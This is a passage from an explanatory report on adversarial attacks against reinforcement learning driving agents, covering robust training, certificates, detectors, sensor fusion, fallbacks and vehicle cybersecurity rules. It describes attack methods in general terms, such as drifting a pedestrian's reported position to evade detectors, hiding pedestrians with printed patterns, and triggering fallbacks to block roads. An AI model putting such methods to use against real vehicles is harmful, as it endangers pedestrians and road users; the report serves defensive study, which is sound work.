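| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 |

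RADIAL also used less computing time, 17 hours in total compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. But in Jumper, a game with randomly generated levels, a RADIAL agent scored 6.6 on its training levels without an attack, compared with 8.7 for ordinary PPO.

### When a stronger attack lowers the score

A robustness score from an attack shows only how the agent fares against that attack. For example, the Ant agent trained with SA-PPO earned 3,412 points under the robust Sarsa attack, the strongest available when Zhang and colleagues developed the method. The learned attacker of 2021 reduced this to 2,511. The defence still helped a great deal, but the earlier score had overstated the agent's robustness by about a third.

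SA-DQN's results in Road Runner raise a similar doubt. In the 2020 tests, the score barely changed when the researchers ran their gradient attack for 50 steps instead of 10. That result is reassuring only about attacks that try to change the agent's action without looking for a harmful one. Oikarinen and colleagues computed the *greedy worst-case reward*. At each step, they used bounds on the network's output to list the actions that might rank highest under some permitted report, then made the agent take the worst of them. SA-DQN scored 44,300 under the gradient attack and 0 on this measure.

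This does not prove that an attacker could reduce the score to zero, because the bounds are cautious and the list may include actions that no real report would produce. But choosing the worst action at each step can miss a more damaging sequence. In short tests on the game Freeway, this greedy estimate matched an exhaustive search at three of five budgets and in 37 of 40 episodes at the other two. The true worst case for SA-DQN in Road Runner could lie anywhere between 0 and 44,300, and the gradient attack alone did not show that the range was so wide.

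### Certificates from bounds on Q-values

A certificate is a proof, used in place of a search for attacks. A program starts with the range of possible true inputs, such as a reported position plus or minus half a metre, and calculates how high and how low every value can go in each layer of the network. The exact limits usually take too long to compute. Looser limits are much faster to compute and still valid, because they always contain the exact range.

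Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use these bounds to choose the action. Checks on image classifiers usually only flag a decision as unreliable, but an agent has to do something at every step. Their method works with an already trained DQN and picks the action whose lowest possible Q-value is highest. It also allows a separate budget for each input. (They call the method CARRL, a name that Wei and colleagues later gave to an unrelated driving method.)

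Suppose a very small network receives one number, x, the pedestrian's position in metres relative to the kerb, with positive values in the road. It computes

Q(brake) = −4 and Q(drive on) = −40 · max(0, x + 0.25).

The observation is x = −0.5, half a metre back on the pavement. Driving on has a Q-value of 0, so an ordinary DQN drives on. If the true position may differ by up to 0.5 metres, then:

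1. x lies between −1 and 0.
2. x + 0.25 lies between −0.75 and 0.25.
3. max(0, x + 0.25) lies between 0 and 0.25.
4. Q(drive on) lies between −10 and 0.

The worst case for driving on is −10, compared with −4 for braking, so the robust rule brakes. With a budget of 0.3 metres, the worst case for driving on would be only −2, and the car would continue. With a budget of 2 metres, the car would brake for anyone within 2.15 metres of the kerb, including people waiting for a bus.

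If the true position is within the budget, the certificate guarantees that the network's Q-value for braking is no lower than −4. It doesn't guarantee that the network's estimate is right, and it doesn't account for attacks at later steps. Everett and colleagues report greater robustness to noise and attacks in simulated pedestrian avoidance, pole balancing and Pong.

The bounds have to be calculated while the agent is running. Everett and colleagues built on a method that can check a digit classifier on one image in under 200 milliseconds. The braking agent makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, but its network has only fifteen inputs and would probably be much faster to check.

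### From certified actions to a certified return

An episode's score is guaranteed if bounds show that no permitted false observation can change the agent's action at any step. Zhang and colleagues obtained this guarantee in Pong with SA-DQN at a budget of 1/255. In Bank Heist they could certify 98.4% of the actions, and in Road Runner 47.5%. These results depended on training with convex relaxation. When they trained SA-DQN with gradient search instead, they could not certify any actions in the four games.

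One uncertified action invalidates the proof for the whole episode, because it may lead to a state that the agent never visited in the test. The number of possible futures then multiplies, and four braking levels over fifteen steps give about a billion sequences of actions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that certifying the return in this way is infeasible for most reinforcement learning tasks. Even the Pong certificate covers only the episodes tested, and Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence" because such training provides no certificate for new inputs.

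In *randomised smoothing*, the agent adds random noise to its own observations, which makes a slightly false observation harder to distinguish from a true one. *CROP* (2021) averages each Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and shows that these averages can change only gradually as the observation changes. Suppose all Q-values lie between −100 and 0, and the averages at the crosswalk equal the invented values used above. Strong braking then keeps a higher average than medium braking under any perturbation with a Euclidean size below 0.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and a higher average than no braking up to about 1.0σ. The car is therefore certified to keep braking under perturbations about five times as large as those under which it is certified to keep braking equally hard.

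Kumar, Levine and Feizi extend smoothing to whole episodes in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021). If the noisy agent succeeds with probability p without an attacker, then under attack it succeeds with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The budget ε limits the Euclidean size of all the perturbations in the episode taken together. The attacker may adapt to what has happened so far.

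Suppose the car avoids a collision in 99.9% of episodes with position noise of σ = 0.5 metres. The guarantee is then 98.2% for a total perturbation of 0.5 metres, but only 54% for 1.5 metres. An attacker who moves the pedestrian by 2 metres in each of six reports uses a total of √6 × 2 ≈ 4.9 metres, which reduces the guarantee to practically zero. Raising it to 90% would take noise of about 2.7 metres, and the car would still have to succeed 99.9% of the time, even though it would struggle to distinguish the road from the pavement.

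### Two defences tested on a left turn

The two left-turn studies, from the same research group, include defences designed for driving. Both studies train the agent against an attacker that is rewarded only for collisions. The researchers call this a *general-sum* game because the attacker's reward is not simply the negative of the agent's reward.

In the October 2025 method of Fan and colleagues, the attacker observes the traffic and picks the acceleration it wants the car to choose. A gradient search of 50 steps then finds the permitted false observation that brings the car's output closest to that acceleration. The attacker can do this at every step. The agent maximises its return subject to two constraints:

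- For true observations, its actions must have a low collision risk according to the attacker's own critic, which has learned to predict which actions lead to crashes.
- The average squared difference between its actions for true and false observations must stay below 0.01.

The weights on these constraints rise automatically when the agent violates them. The first constraint addresses a problem with simpler adversarial training, which makes agents lose the ability to drive when nobody attacks them.

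In the January 2026 method of Wei and colleagues, the attacker can strike at only five steps per episode, and it learns separately when to strike and which acceleration to aim for. Attacked steps would be rare in the agent's training data, so the program stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. It also limits the shift in the agent's action probabilities, but only at attacked steps.

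The table gives collision rates in the SUMO simulator. SAC is the undefended algorithm that Wei and colleagues based their agent on, and DARRL is an earlier robust driving method that both studies used for comparison.

| Study and agent | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, SAC | 0% | 0.6% | 64.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Fan and colleagues, DARRL | 1.5% | 2.5% | 42.8% | 31.8% | – |
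| Fan and colleagues, new method | 0% | 4.0% | 25.5% | 12.8% | – |
| Wei and colleagues, SAC | 10.8% | – | 56.7% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Wei and colleagues, DARRL | 18.3% | – | 51.8% | 57.8% | 65.2% |
| Wei and colleagues, new method | 0% | – | 3.7% | 4.4% | 38.7% |

These are large improvements, and neither new agent crashed without an attack. Fan and colleagues claim a success rate at least 27.9% higher than that of earlier methods, which is a relative increase, from 68.2% to 87.2%. At the smallest budget, their agent crashed more often than undefended SAC. Wei and colleagues report that collision rates fell by at least 22.66%, by which they mean percentage points. At the largest budget, their agent crashed in 38.7% of episodes, compared with 61.3% for the best competing method, a version of SAC with safety constraints.

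The agent of Fan and colleagues also crashed less often at a budget of 0.05 (12.8%) than at 0.03 (25.5%). An attacker with the larger budget can use every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so the strongest attacker cannot do worse with it. Unless the researchers trained a different agent for each budget, the attack at 0.05 was too weak, and the strongest attack at that budget would have caused a crash rate of at least 25.5%, apart from sampling error.

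Wei and colleagues' agent may be safer partly because it drives more slowly. Without an attack, it averaged 10.98 metres per second, about 15% less than PPO, which shortens the braking distance by about 28%. Speed probably isn't the whole explanation, because SAC with safety constraints slowed to 11.7 metres per second at a budget of 0.05 and still crashed in half of its episodes. An undefended agent limited to the same speed would have been a useful comparison.

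### Whether robustness carries over

Wei and colleagues also tested their agent against an unfamiliar attacker, one with no limit on the number of steps it could attack. The agent's collision rate was 26.83% lower than that of a version trained against such continuous attacks, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. It was safer partly because more episodes ended with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn.

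Robustness sometimes extends to perturbations larger than those used in training. The RADIAL agent trained on Pong at 1/255 still scored a perfect 21 at 5/255, while SA-DQN fell from 21 to −19.75. RADIAL agents also remained robust on new game levels. In FruitBot, where levels are random, a RADIAL agent scored 26.1 on unfamiliar levels without an attack and 25.8 at 5/255, while ordinary PPO dropped from 26.1 to 8.5.

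Other kinds of change are harder to withstand. Korkmaz found that small rotations and shifts of the image ruined the performance of SA-DQN and RADIAL agents in some games, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports an attack that defeats existing defences by changing what the image depicts. In one test by Fan and colleagues, small gradient perturbations barely changed the undefended TD3 agent's actions, but the agent crashed in 77% of episodes against their trained attacker at a budget of 0.05.

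Oikarinen and colleagues would accept much of this criticism. They call the restriction to norm limits an important limitation and warn that words such as "robustness" may lead non-experts to expect more than the methods deliver. They reply that their method can be extended to changes such as rotation or brightness. Zhang and colleagues also defend the narrower goal, arguing that sensor errors are often small and that their penalty sometimes improves performance even without an attacker.

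The reply works for changes in rotation and brightness, which leave the correct action the same, but not for an attacker who can make an occupied crosswalk look exactly like an empty one. A policy that sees only the current image must then either brake at every empty crosswalk or drive through some occupied ones, and no training method can change this unless the car has some other evidence about the pedestrian.

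## Detecting false observations and falling back safely

A robust policy acts well on a false observation even if nothing in the car detects that it is false. A detector leaves the policy unchanged and raises an alarm, and another part of the system must then respond. The detector may use evidence that the policy lacks, such as an image from half a second earlier or a reading from another sensor.

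Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that robust policies can handle small perturbations but often fail against large ones. For large perturbations, they recommend a two-step defence in which an alarm triggers a contingency plan, as intrusion detection does in computer networks.

### What a detector can compare

The simplest check compares a single observation with those from normal driving. One common tool is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reproduce normal images. It reproduces unfamiliar images badly, so a large error is suspicious. The check can expose noise that no camera would produce, but it misses a realistic false image of an empty crosswalk.

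A second check predicts the observation from earlier ones and from the car's own actions. If the pedestrian was 20 metres away and the car drove on at 50 km/h for a tenth of a second, she should now be about 18.6 metres away. A pedestrian who vanishes from the middle of the road fails this check, unless a van could have hidden her. An attacker can evade it by changing her reported position slowly. A shift of 0.1 metres per step looks like she is walking back to the kerb at 1 metre per second. But moving her two metres this way takes two seconds, during which the car travels 28 metres, so the attacker has to begin much earlier.

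The remaining check compares independent sensors. It can expose a false history that is realistic and consistent throughout, because an unaffected sensor still gives correct readings. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* similarly states that one true observation is enough to expose an invented sequence of images, if it arrives before the harm is done.

| False observation | Abnormal by itself? | Conflicts with earlier observations? | Conflicts with an independent sensor? |
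|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise across the image | Yes | Usually | Only if the noise changes what the software detects |
| Pedestrian vanishes between two images | No | Yes, unless something could hide her | Yes |
| Pedestrian drifts to the pavement at walking pace | No | No | Yes |
| Pedestrian missing since before she came into view | No | No | Yes |
| Object that misleads both sensors in the same way | Possibly | Possibly | No |

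The same paper tested two history-based detectors on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. Both measured how much each image differed from the one before. One raised an alarm after three unusually large changes in a row. The other, CUSUM, adds up how far each change exceeds the normal level plus an allowance, here 1.5, and raises an alarm when the total passes 3. For example, if every change is 2.5 above normal, the total grows by 1 per step and passes 3 at the fourth, but if every change is only 1.4 above normal, the total never grows.

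Both detectors caught all the attacks with a budget of 15/255, but only one of the three with a budget of 1/255. They missed a one-degree rotation, a one-pixel shift and both versions of SHIFT, the paper's own attack, which can remove pedestrians from an image. The comparison does not include false-alarm rates. If false observations have exactly the same statistics as normal ones, no test of the observations alone does better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on this theoretical limit in their illusory attacks, which are restricted by how far they change the statistics of the victim's whole experience, not by the size of each perturbation.

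### A detector for a highway agent

In *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues tested how well attacks can be detected from single observations. Their PPO agent drives on a simulated highway, using the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles to choose whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The attacks forced it to constantly slow down, speed up or switch lanes.

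The detector uses the policy network's activations, which the car has to compute anyway. The researchers tested eleven standard anomaly detectors, each trained on 500 normal samples and no attacks.

They scored the detectors by the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Eight of the eleven scored 1.00, rounded, on all three attacks, and the weakest scored about 0.90. An AUC that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, which sets a minimum for the detection rate. A detector that missed more than 5% of attacked observations at a false-alarm rate of 10% would miss at least as many at every lower rate, and would lose more than 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the area. So these eight detected at least 95% of attacked observations at 10% false alarms. By the same argument, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50% at 1%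 false alarms and to zero at 0.5%.

The scores are for the largest perturbation tested, which had a Euclidean size of 3.0. Each input lies between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of this size can move nine inputs from one end of their range to the other. Smaller perturbations are probably harder to detect.

Pintor and colleagues then measured crashes with one of the best detectors, its threshold set to give 10% false alarms. When the detector raised an alarm, they ended the run, as if the car had stopped in the emergency lane. They report that this prevented the crashes the attacks had caused.

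Some of that benefit may have come from false alarms, because a car that has already stopped cannot crash in this test. A run lasts up to 40 steps. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, about half of all normal runs end within seven steps and only 1.5% reach the fortieth. A comparison with a car that has no detector but a 10% chance of stopping at each step would have shown how much the detector contributed.

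The attacker in these tests also did not account for the detector. An attacker who knows the detector can search for an observation that changes the agent's action and keeps the anomaly score low. SHIFT does this with an autoencoder, and its images had lower reconstruction errors than images from attacks with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

### Why one false alarm in 100,000 is too many

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would raise a false alarm every second on average. Even with a rate of one in 100,000, it would raise one about every three hours of driving.

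For a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that is 3,600 false alarms a day. If an attacker struck one of these cars every day, which is surely far too pessimistic, and the detector always caught it, only one alarm in 3,601 would be real. Anyone responding to the alarms would soon expect the next one to be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 360 million decisions.

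Small tests cannot establish such rates. If a detector raises no alarm on 1,000 normal samples, a tester can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.3%, which allows up to 108 false alarms an hour at ten samples a second. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent samples without an alarm. Collecting that many samples takes more than eight hours of driving, and in practice far more, because successive observations are similar and therefore not independent.

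The system could wait for three alarms in a row before it reacts. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and there are ten steps per second, three false alarms in a row occur about once every 28 hours. Waiting adds two steps to the reaction time, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. But false alarms are unlikely to be independent, since low sun or roadworks can make every observation unusual for minutes.

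### Reconstructing the true state

A system can also try to repair a false observation. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep track of every state that could be the true one. At each step, the method:

1. takes all the states that were possible before and works out where the agent's action could have led from each;
2. keeps only those within the perturbation budget of the new observation;
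3. chooses the action whose worst Q-value across the remaining states is highest.

Suppose the attacker can shift the pedestrian's reported position by up to 1 metre, and she can move at most 0.2 metres per step. The first report puts her 2 metres into the road, so she is between 1 and 3 metres in. One step later she must be between 0.8 and 3.2 metres in. If the next report puts her 0.5 metres in, that report alone would mean she could be anywhere from 0.5 metres back on the pavement to 1.5 metres into the road. Combined with the earlier range, it leaves only 0.8 to 1.5 metres, so she must be in the road and the car should brake.

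If no possible state is consistent with a report, either the attacker exceeded the assumed budget or the assumption about her speed was wrong, so the method could also serve as a detector. But if the attacker reports 0.5 metres in every observation, starting with the first, the history never narrows the range of possible states.

Keeping an exact list of states is infeasible for most tasks. BP-DQN, one of the paper's two algorithms, instead uses a recurrent network to produce 30 guesses about the true state. Sun and Zheng tested it in a small maze where the agent received a reward of 200 for reaching gold and a penalty for hitting a bomb. Attacks could shift the agent's observed position by up to one step.

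BP-DQN scored 163 without an attack and between 114 and 177 under three attacks. An ordinary DQN scored between −53 and 98 under the same attacks. BP-DQN guesses the state and plans for the worst, and both parts mattered. Under one of the attacks, it scored 176 with both parts, 46 when it only guessed the state, and −71 when it only planned for the worst.

DP-DQN, the paper's algorithm for images, cleans each image without using history. It does this with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step. It produces four cleaned versions and chooses the action whose lowest value across them is highest. In Pong, with an attack budget of 15/255, it scored 19.3 against PA-AD, while Sun and Zheng measured −20 for SA-DQN. Without an attack, it scored 19.9, slightly below SA-DQN's 21. On a desktop graphics card, the more thorough version of DP-DQN processed 6.6 images a second, too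 slow for ten decisions a second, while a faster version processed 93.

*DMBP* (Diffusion Model-Based Predictor; Yang and Xu, 2024) applies diffusion to observations that are lists of measurements. It starts from the received observation and removes noise in steps, guided by the last action and its own earlier reconstructions. It repeats this process 50 times and passes the average result to an unchanged policy.

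Each reconstruction relies on earlier ones, so errors can build up. Yang and Xu therefore trained DMBP on short sequences in which it had to work from its own estimates. On a simulated Hopper, errors built up severely after training on single steps, but sequences of six steps were long enough to prevent this.

The table gives scores for one of the five kinds of agent tested, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The attack searches for the largest change in the agent's action.

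| Robot | No perturbation | Random noise, without → with DMBP | Attack, without → with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95.7 | 25.9 → 85.9 | 9.9 → 38.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 47.7 | 30.1 → 45.6 | 22.3 → 34.5 |
| Walker | 93.1 | 19.2 → 91.3 | 7.2 → 66.1 |

DMBP removed most of the damage from random noise but less of the damage from attacks. The attacks were also weak, because Yang and Xu picked the worst of 20 random perturbations instead of optimising one. These robots have 11 to 17 inputs, so random samples rarely come close to the worst perturbation. Yang and Xu did pick the worst case after DMBP had processed the samples, so the attacks took the defence into account.

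DMBP can also fill in missing measurements, which would be useful if a detector identified a faulty sensor and the car ignored that sensor's readings. But *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that DMBP relied on a true initial state and performed poorly without further help in tests with unknown offsets in the observations. DMBP's users also had to set the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and size of noise.

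On a simulated highway, DMBP raised a PPO agent's return under a norm-limited attack from 2.7 to 16.8, compared with 22.5 without an attack. Under the two versions of SHIFT, the defended agent earned only 4.4 and 2.5. DMBP removes noise, which doesn't restore a pedestrian whom the attacker has replaced with a realistic stretch of empty road.

### Independent sensors

A second sensor can supply the missing evidence. If each of two sensors independently misses the pedestrian in 1% of steps, both miss her in only one step in 10,000. However, they disagree in about 2% of steps, or once every five seconds, so the car cannot stop at every disagreement. It needs a rule for deciding which sensor to believe:

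- If the car brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian, an attacker has to deceive both to hide her but only one to make the car stop.
- If it brakes only when both detect her, deceiving one is enough to hide her.
- If it follows two sensors out of three, the attacker has to deceive two for either purpose.

These rules help only if the sensors fail independently. The two cameras of a stereo system do not fail independently, since a single striped pattern can mislead both. An attacker can also try to design an object that misleads several kinds of sensor.

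A network that combines two sensors can still be vulnerable when only one is attacked. The heat sources described earlier affected only the thermal camera, but they also weakened models that combined thermal and ordinary images. When a model merges both images into a single answer, any disagreement between them may go unnoticed. To use a second sensor as a check, the system has to evaluate each sensor's data separately before combining the results.

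### What the car does after an alarm

An alarm signals that an observation may be false, but not what is really on the road. Slowing down helps even without that information. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car needs 23.2 metres to stop short of the pedestrian from 50 km/h, but only 11.3 metres from 30 km/h.

Other responses depend on information or time that the car may not have. To pull over, it has to use the same sensors that triggered the alarm to find a free space. If it hands control to a driver, it keeps moving while the driver reacts. Braking in the lane requires the least information but leaves a stationary car in traffic.

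A simple rule-based monitor can override the policy without waiting for an anomaly alarm, for example by braking whenever the time to collision falls below a threshold. The rule is easy to inspect and uses no neural network that an attacker could fool. But if the monitor receives the same list of objects as the policy, and a pedestrian is missing from it, the monitor will not brake for them. The same weakness appeared in the OpenPilot tests, where emergency braking prevented far fewer accidents when it used the falsified distance than when it had its own sensor.

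Attackers can also exploit the fallback itself. An attacker who cannot fake a convincing empty crosswalk may still be able to produce crude noise that sets off the detector, and if every alarm stops the car, the noise is enough to block a road. Pintor and colleagues count forcing the car to stop in its lane as an attack, while their own fallback stops it in the emergency lane. On a street without an emergency lane, the fallback would have the same result as the attack. The checkerboard pattern in the University of Florida's driving test could also trigger automatic braking.

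A gradual response makes such attacks less rewarding. The car could slow down at the first alarm, check an independent sensor, and stop only if the conflict persists. But checking takes time, and in the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car has about 1.2 seconds to finish checking before it must brake fully.

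## What vehicle safety and security rules require

Engineers divide the ways in which a car's electronics can become dangerous into three fields, each with its own industry standard:

- *Functional safety* (ISO 26262) covers faults, such as a broken camera cable.
- *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448) covers performance limits without a fault, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian against low sun.
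- *Cybersecurity* (ISO/SAE 21434) covers attacks.

An attack that edits the car's internal list of objects clearly belongs to the third field. A printed pattern is harder to classify, because nothing in the car has failed and nobody has broken into it, so the network's mistake looks like a performance limit. But somebody put the pattern there on purpose, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

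An attacker's stripes can mislead stereo cameras, and a fence with regular bars can cause the same error by accident. ISO 21448 covers the accidental case. An engineer applying that standard asks how often the car will meet such a fence, and may reasonably accept the risk if it is very rare. That frequency is irrelevant to an attacker, who can put the stripes beside a chosen crosswalk. A manufacturer therefore has to assess the same weakness for both safety and security, and could miss the attack if each team leaves it to the other.

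ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, extends the first two fields to components such as neural networks. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by these components' errors or inadequate outputs. Failure to detect a pedestrian is an inadequate output whether the cause is low sun or a printed pattern. But the specification is guidance, not law, and does not replace a threat analysis.

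### What the cybersecurity rules cover

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle forum also writes rules for countries outside Europe. The manufacturer must:

- have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, with a certificate valid for at most three years;
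- carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers every threat in the regulation's Annex 5 and any other relevant risk;
- put proportionate protections in place and test them before approval;
- monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

The approval authority also tests a sample of the protections, focusing on risks that the manufacturer has rated as high. It is therefore less likely to test protections against an attack that the manufacturer has rated as low-risk.

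Annex 5 names manipulated sensor input, but the protections it lists do not always suit the attack.

| Threat in Annex 5 | Listed protection |
|---|---|
| False messages, including satellite positioning signals | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Malicious messages inside the vehicle | Consider measures to detect them |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
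| Physical manipulation, including of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

The annex's example of the last threat is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. This attack requires no hacking, since the sensor correctly measures a misleading magnetic field, much as a camera correctly records a misleading pattern. But the annex does not mention patterns placed in a camera's view, and access controls cannot stop someone who never touches the car.

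The regulation's definitions do not settle whether a manufacturer must assess a pattern painted on a road. Cyber security is defined as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", which hardly describes paint. But a threat is any potential cause of an unwanted incident, and a risk is the potential for a threat to exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and cause harm, and the paint fits both definitions. Because the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", it probably has to assess the pattern, though it could dispute this.

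If a listed protection is unsuitable, the manufacturer must find another. Comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data, as the annex suggests elsewhere, would help. This is the independent-sensor check described earlier, but the annex says only that it "could" reduce the risk. The regulation also requires data for investigating attacks, but it does not specify that the car must store both the camera's recording and the network's input.

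ISO/SAE 21434 provides a method for the risk assessment. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard. The manufacturer identifies what needs protection and how an attacker could harm it, rates the harm and the feasibility of the attack, and combines the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. It then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. The method can be applied to attacks that use a printed pattern as well as to network hacking, provided the pattern is listed as a threat.

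### The UN regulation on automated driving

A new UN regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, covers how well a car drives, which Regulation No. 155 does not assess. The UN's vehicle forum voted for the new regulation on 24 June 2026, and *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) and *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) both described the rules as adopted.

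The regulation was still legally a draft in late 2026. According to the formal notification of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The manufacturer must submit a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The safety case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The system must avoid collisions, obey traffic law, have a safe fallback and include cybersecurity measures. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and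 real roads, and regulators check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

It is unclear whether a deliberately misleading pattern counts as reasonably foreseeable. Researchers have published such attacks for years, so a manufacturer can hardly claim ignorance, but it could argue that most of the published patterns failed on the commercial cars Wang and colleagues tested.

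The comparison with a human driver leaves similar room for argument. A careful driver would see the pedestrian despite a pattern on the road, so a car that fails to see her is worse than the driver in that situation. Yet the same car could have fewer collisions than human drivers overall, because attacks are rare. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they make the comparison and presumes no single approach to be better. (GlobalAutoRegs is a website that tracks vehicle regulation.)

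Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after sale, but this may miss successful attacks. GlobalAutoRegs summarises possible warning indicators that the European Commission presented in October 2026. One of these, time to collision, distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.832 on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. But if the car calculates time to collision from its own list of objects, a near miss with a pedestrian missing from that list will not appear in the data. Draft guidance on reporting, also on GlobalAutoRegs, refers to cybersecurity threats to safety-relevant electronic control units, which may not cover a near miss caused by paint.

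### The EU AI Act, the United States and China

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is unusually explicit about attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must include measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

Article 15 does not apply directly to the car at the crosswalk. Vehicle type-approval law is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and Article 2 exempts high-risk systems in products under that section from most of the Act, including Article 15. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules. Vehicle law could therefore come to require carmakers to protect against adversarial examples, but the Act itself does not. This describes the 2024 text. The EU amended the Act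 in 2026, so a manufacturer would need to check the current version.

The United States and China have taken different approaches to the parallel UN technical regulation, which countries can adopt through their own laws. In May 2026 the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. Participating countries are expected to start the process of adopting an approved UN text but may decline if they give written reasons, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027. None of the fifteen proposed chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs has cybersecurity in its title. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from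 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative described the national rule as based on the UN draft but more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### A threat assessment for the crosswalk

Suppose a manufacturer applies the method of ISO/SAE 21434 to a driverless taxi and considers an attacker who places a printed pattern near a crosswalk so that the detection software misses a pedestrian. The taxi is travelling at 50 km/h when the pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead.

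**Access.** The attacker needs only a public roadside. This follows from the attack itself and requires no guess about the car's software.

**Severity.** With the delay and braking assumed earlier (0.3 seconds and 6 metres per second squared), the taxi hits her at about 13 km/h if the pattern hides her for 1.5 seconds, 35 km/h if it hides her for 2 seconds, and 48 km/h if it hides her for 2.5 seconds. A manufacturer should rate the harm as severe because the attack could kill her.

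The standard allows an attack's feasibility to be rated by the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment it requires. A printer is cheap and a roadside is easy to reach. An attacker who lacks the expertise to compute a pattern can print one that somebody else has published.

The chance of success is much less certain. Simulated attacks by Wang and colleagues caused collisions with pedestrians in 82% of runs on average, but the pattern was on the pedestrian's own clothing, which an attacker would have to persuade the victim to wear. Published patterns on traffic signs succeeded in 6.67% of tests on commercial cars. Neither figure measures how a pattern beside a crosswalk would affect this taxi. The first would support a high feasibility rating and the second a low one, so severe harm might give a risk value of 5 or only 3 on an illustrative scale.

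To treat this risk, the manufacturer could add an emergency brake with its own sensor. Such a brake prevented every accident in the OpenPilot tests with a falsified distance to the vehicle ahead, but those tests did not involve a pedestrian. The manufacturer could also limit the taxi to 30 km/h near crosswalks. The pattern would then have to hide the pedestrian for about 3.8 seconds, instead of 1.4 at 50 km/h, before the taxi could no longer avoid hitting her. These figures leave out the 3-metre margin used earlier. Insurance would share the cost of an accident but would not protect the pedestrian.

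Some risk remains even with the second sensor, because an attacker might find an object that deceives both sensors or deliberately trigger the emergency brake. The table shows that little of the calculation rests on direct evidence.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Impact speed | 13 to 48 km/h | Calculation from assumed braking and duration |
| Success of the pattern | 6.67% to 82% | Research on other attacks and vehicles |
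| Emergency brake also misses her | 0.1% to 10% | Guess |
| Attacks attempted per year | Unknown | No basis beyond the lack of known cases |

The range for the pattern's success spans a factor of about 12, and the guess about the brake adds another factor of 100, so the estimated risk per attack varies by a factor of about 1,200. The number of attacks is still missing from the estimate. Regulation No. 155 requires the manufacturer to compare the risk with criteria for what is acceptable but sets no numerical limit, so two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same taxi's risk is acceptable.

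### Set tests or the manufacturer's own method

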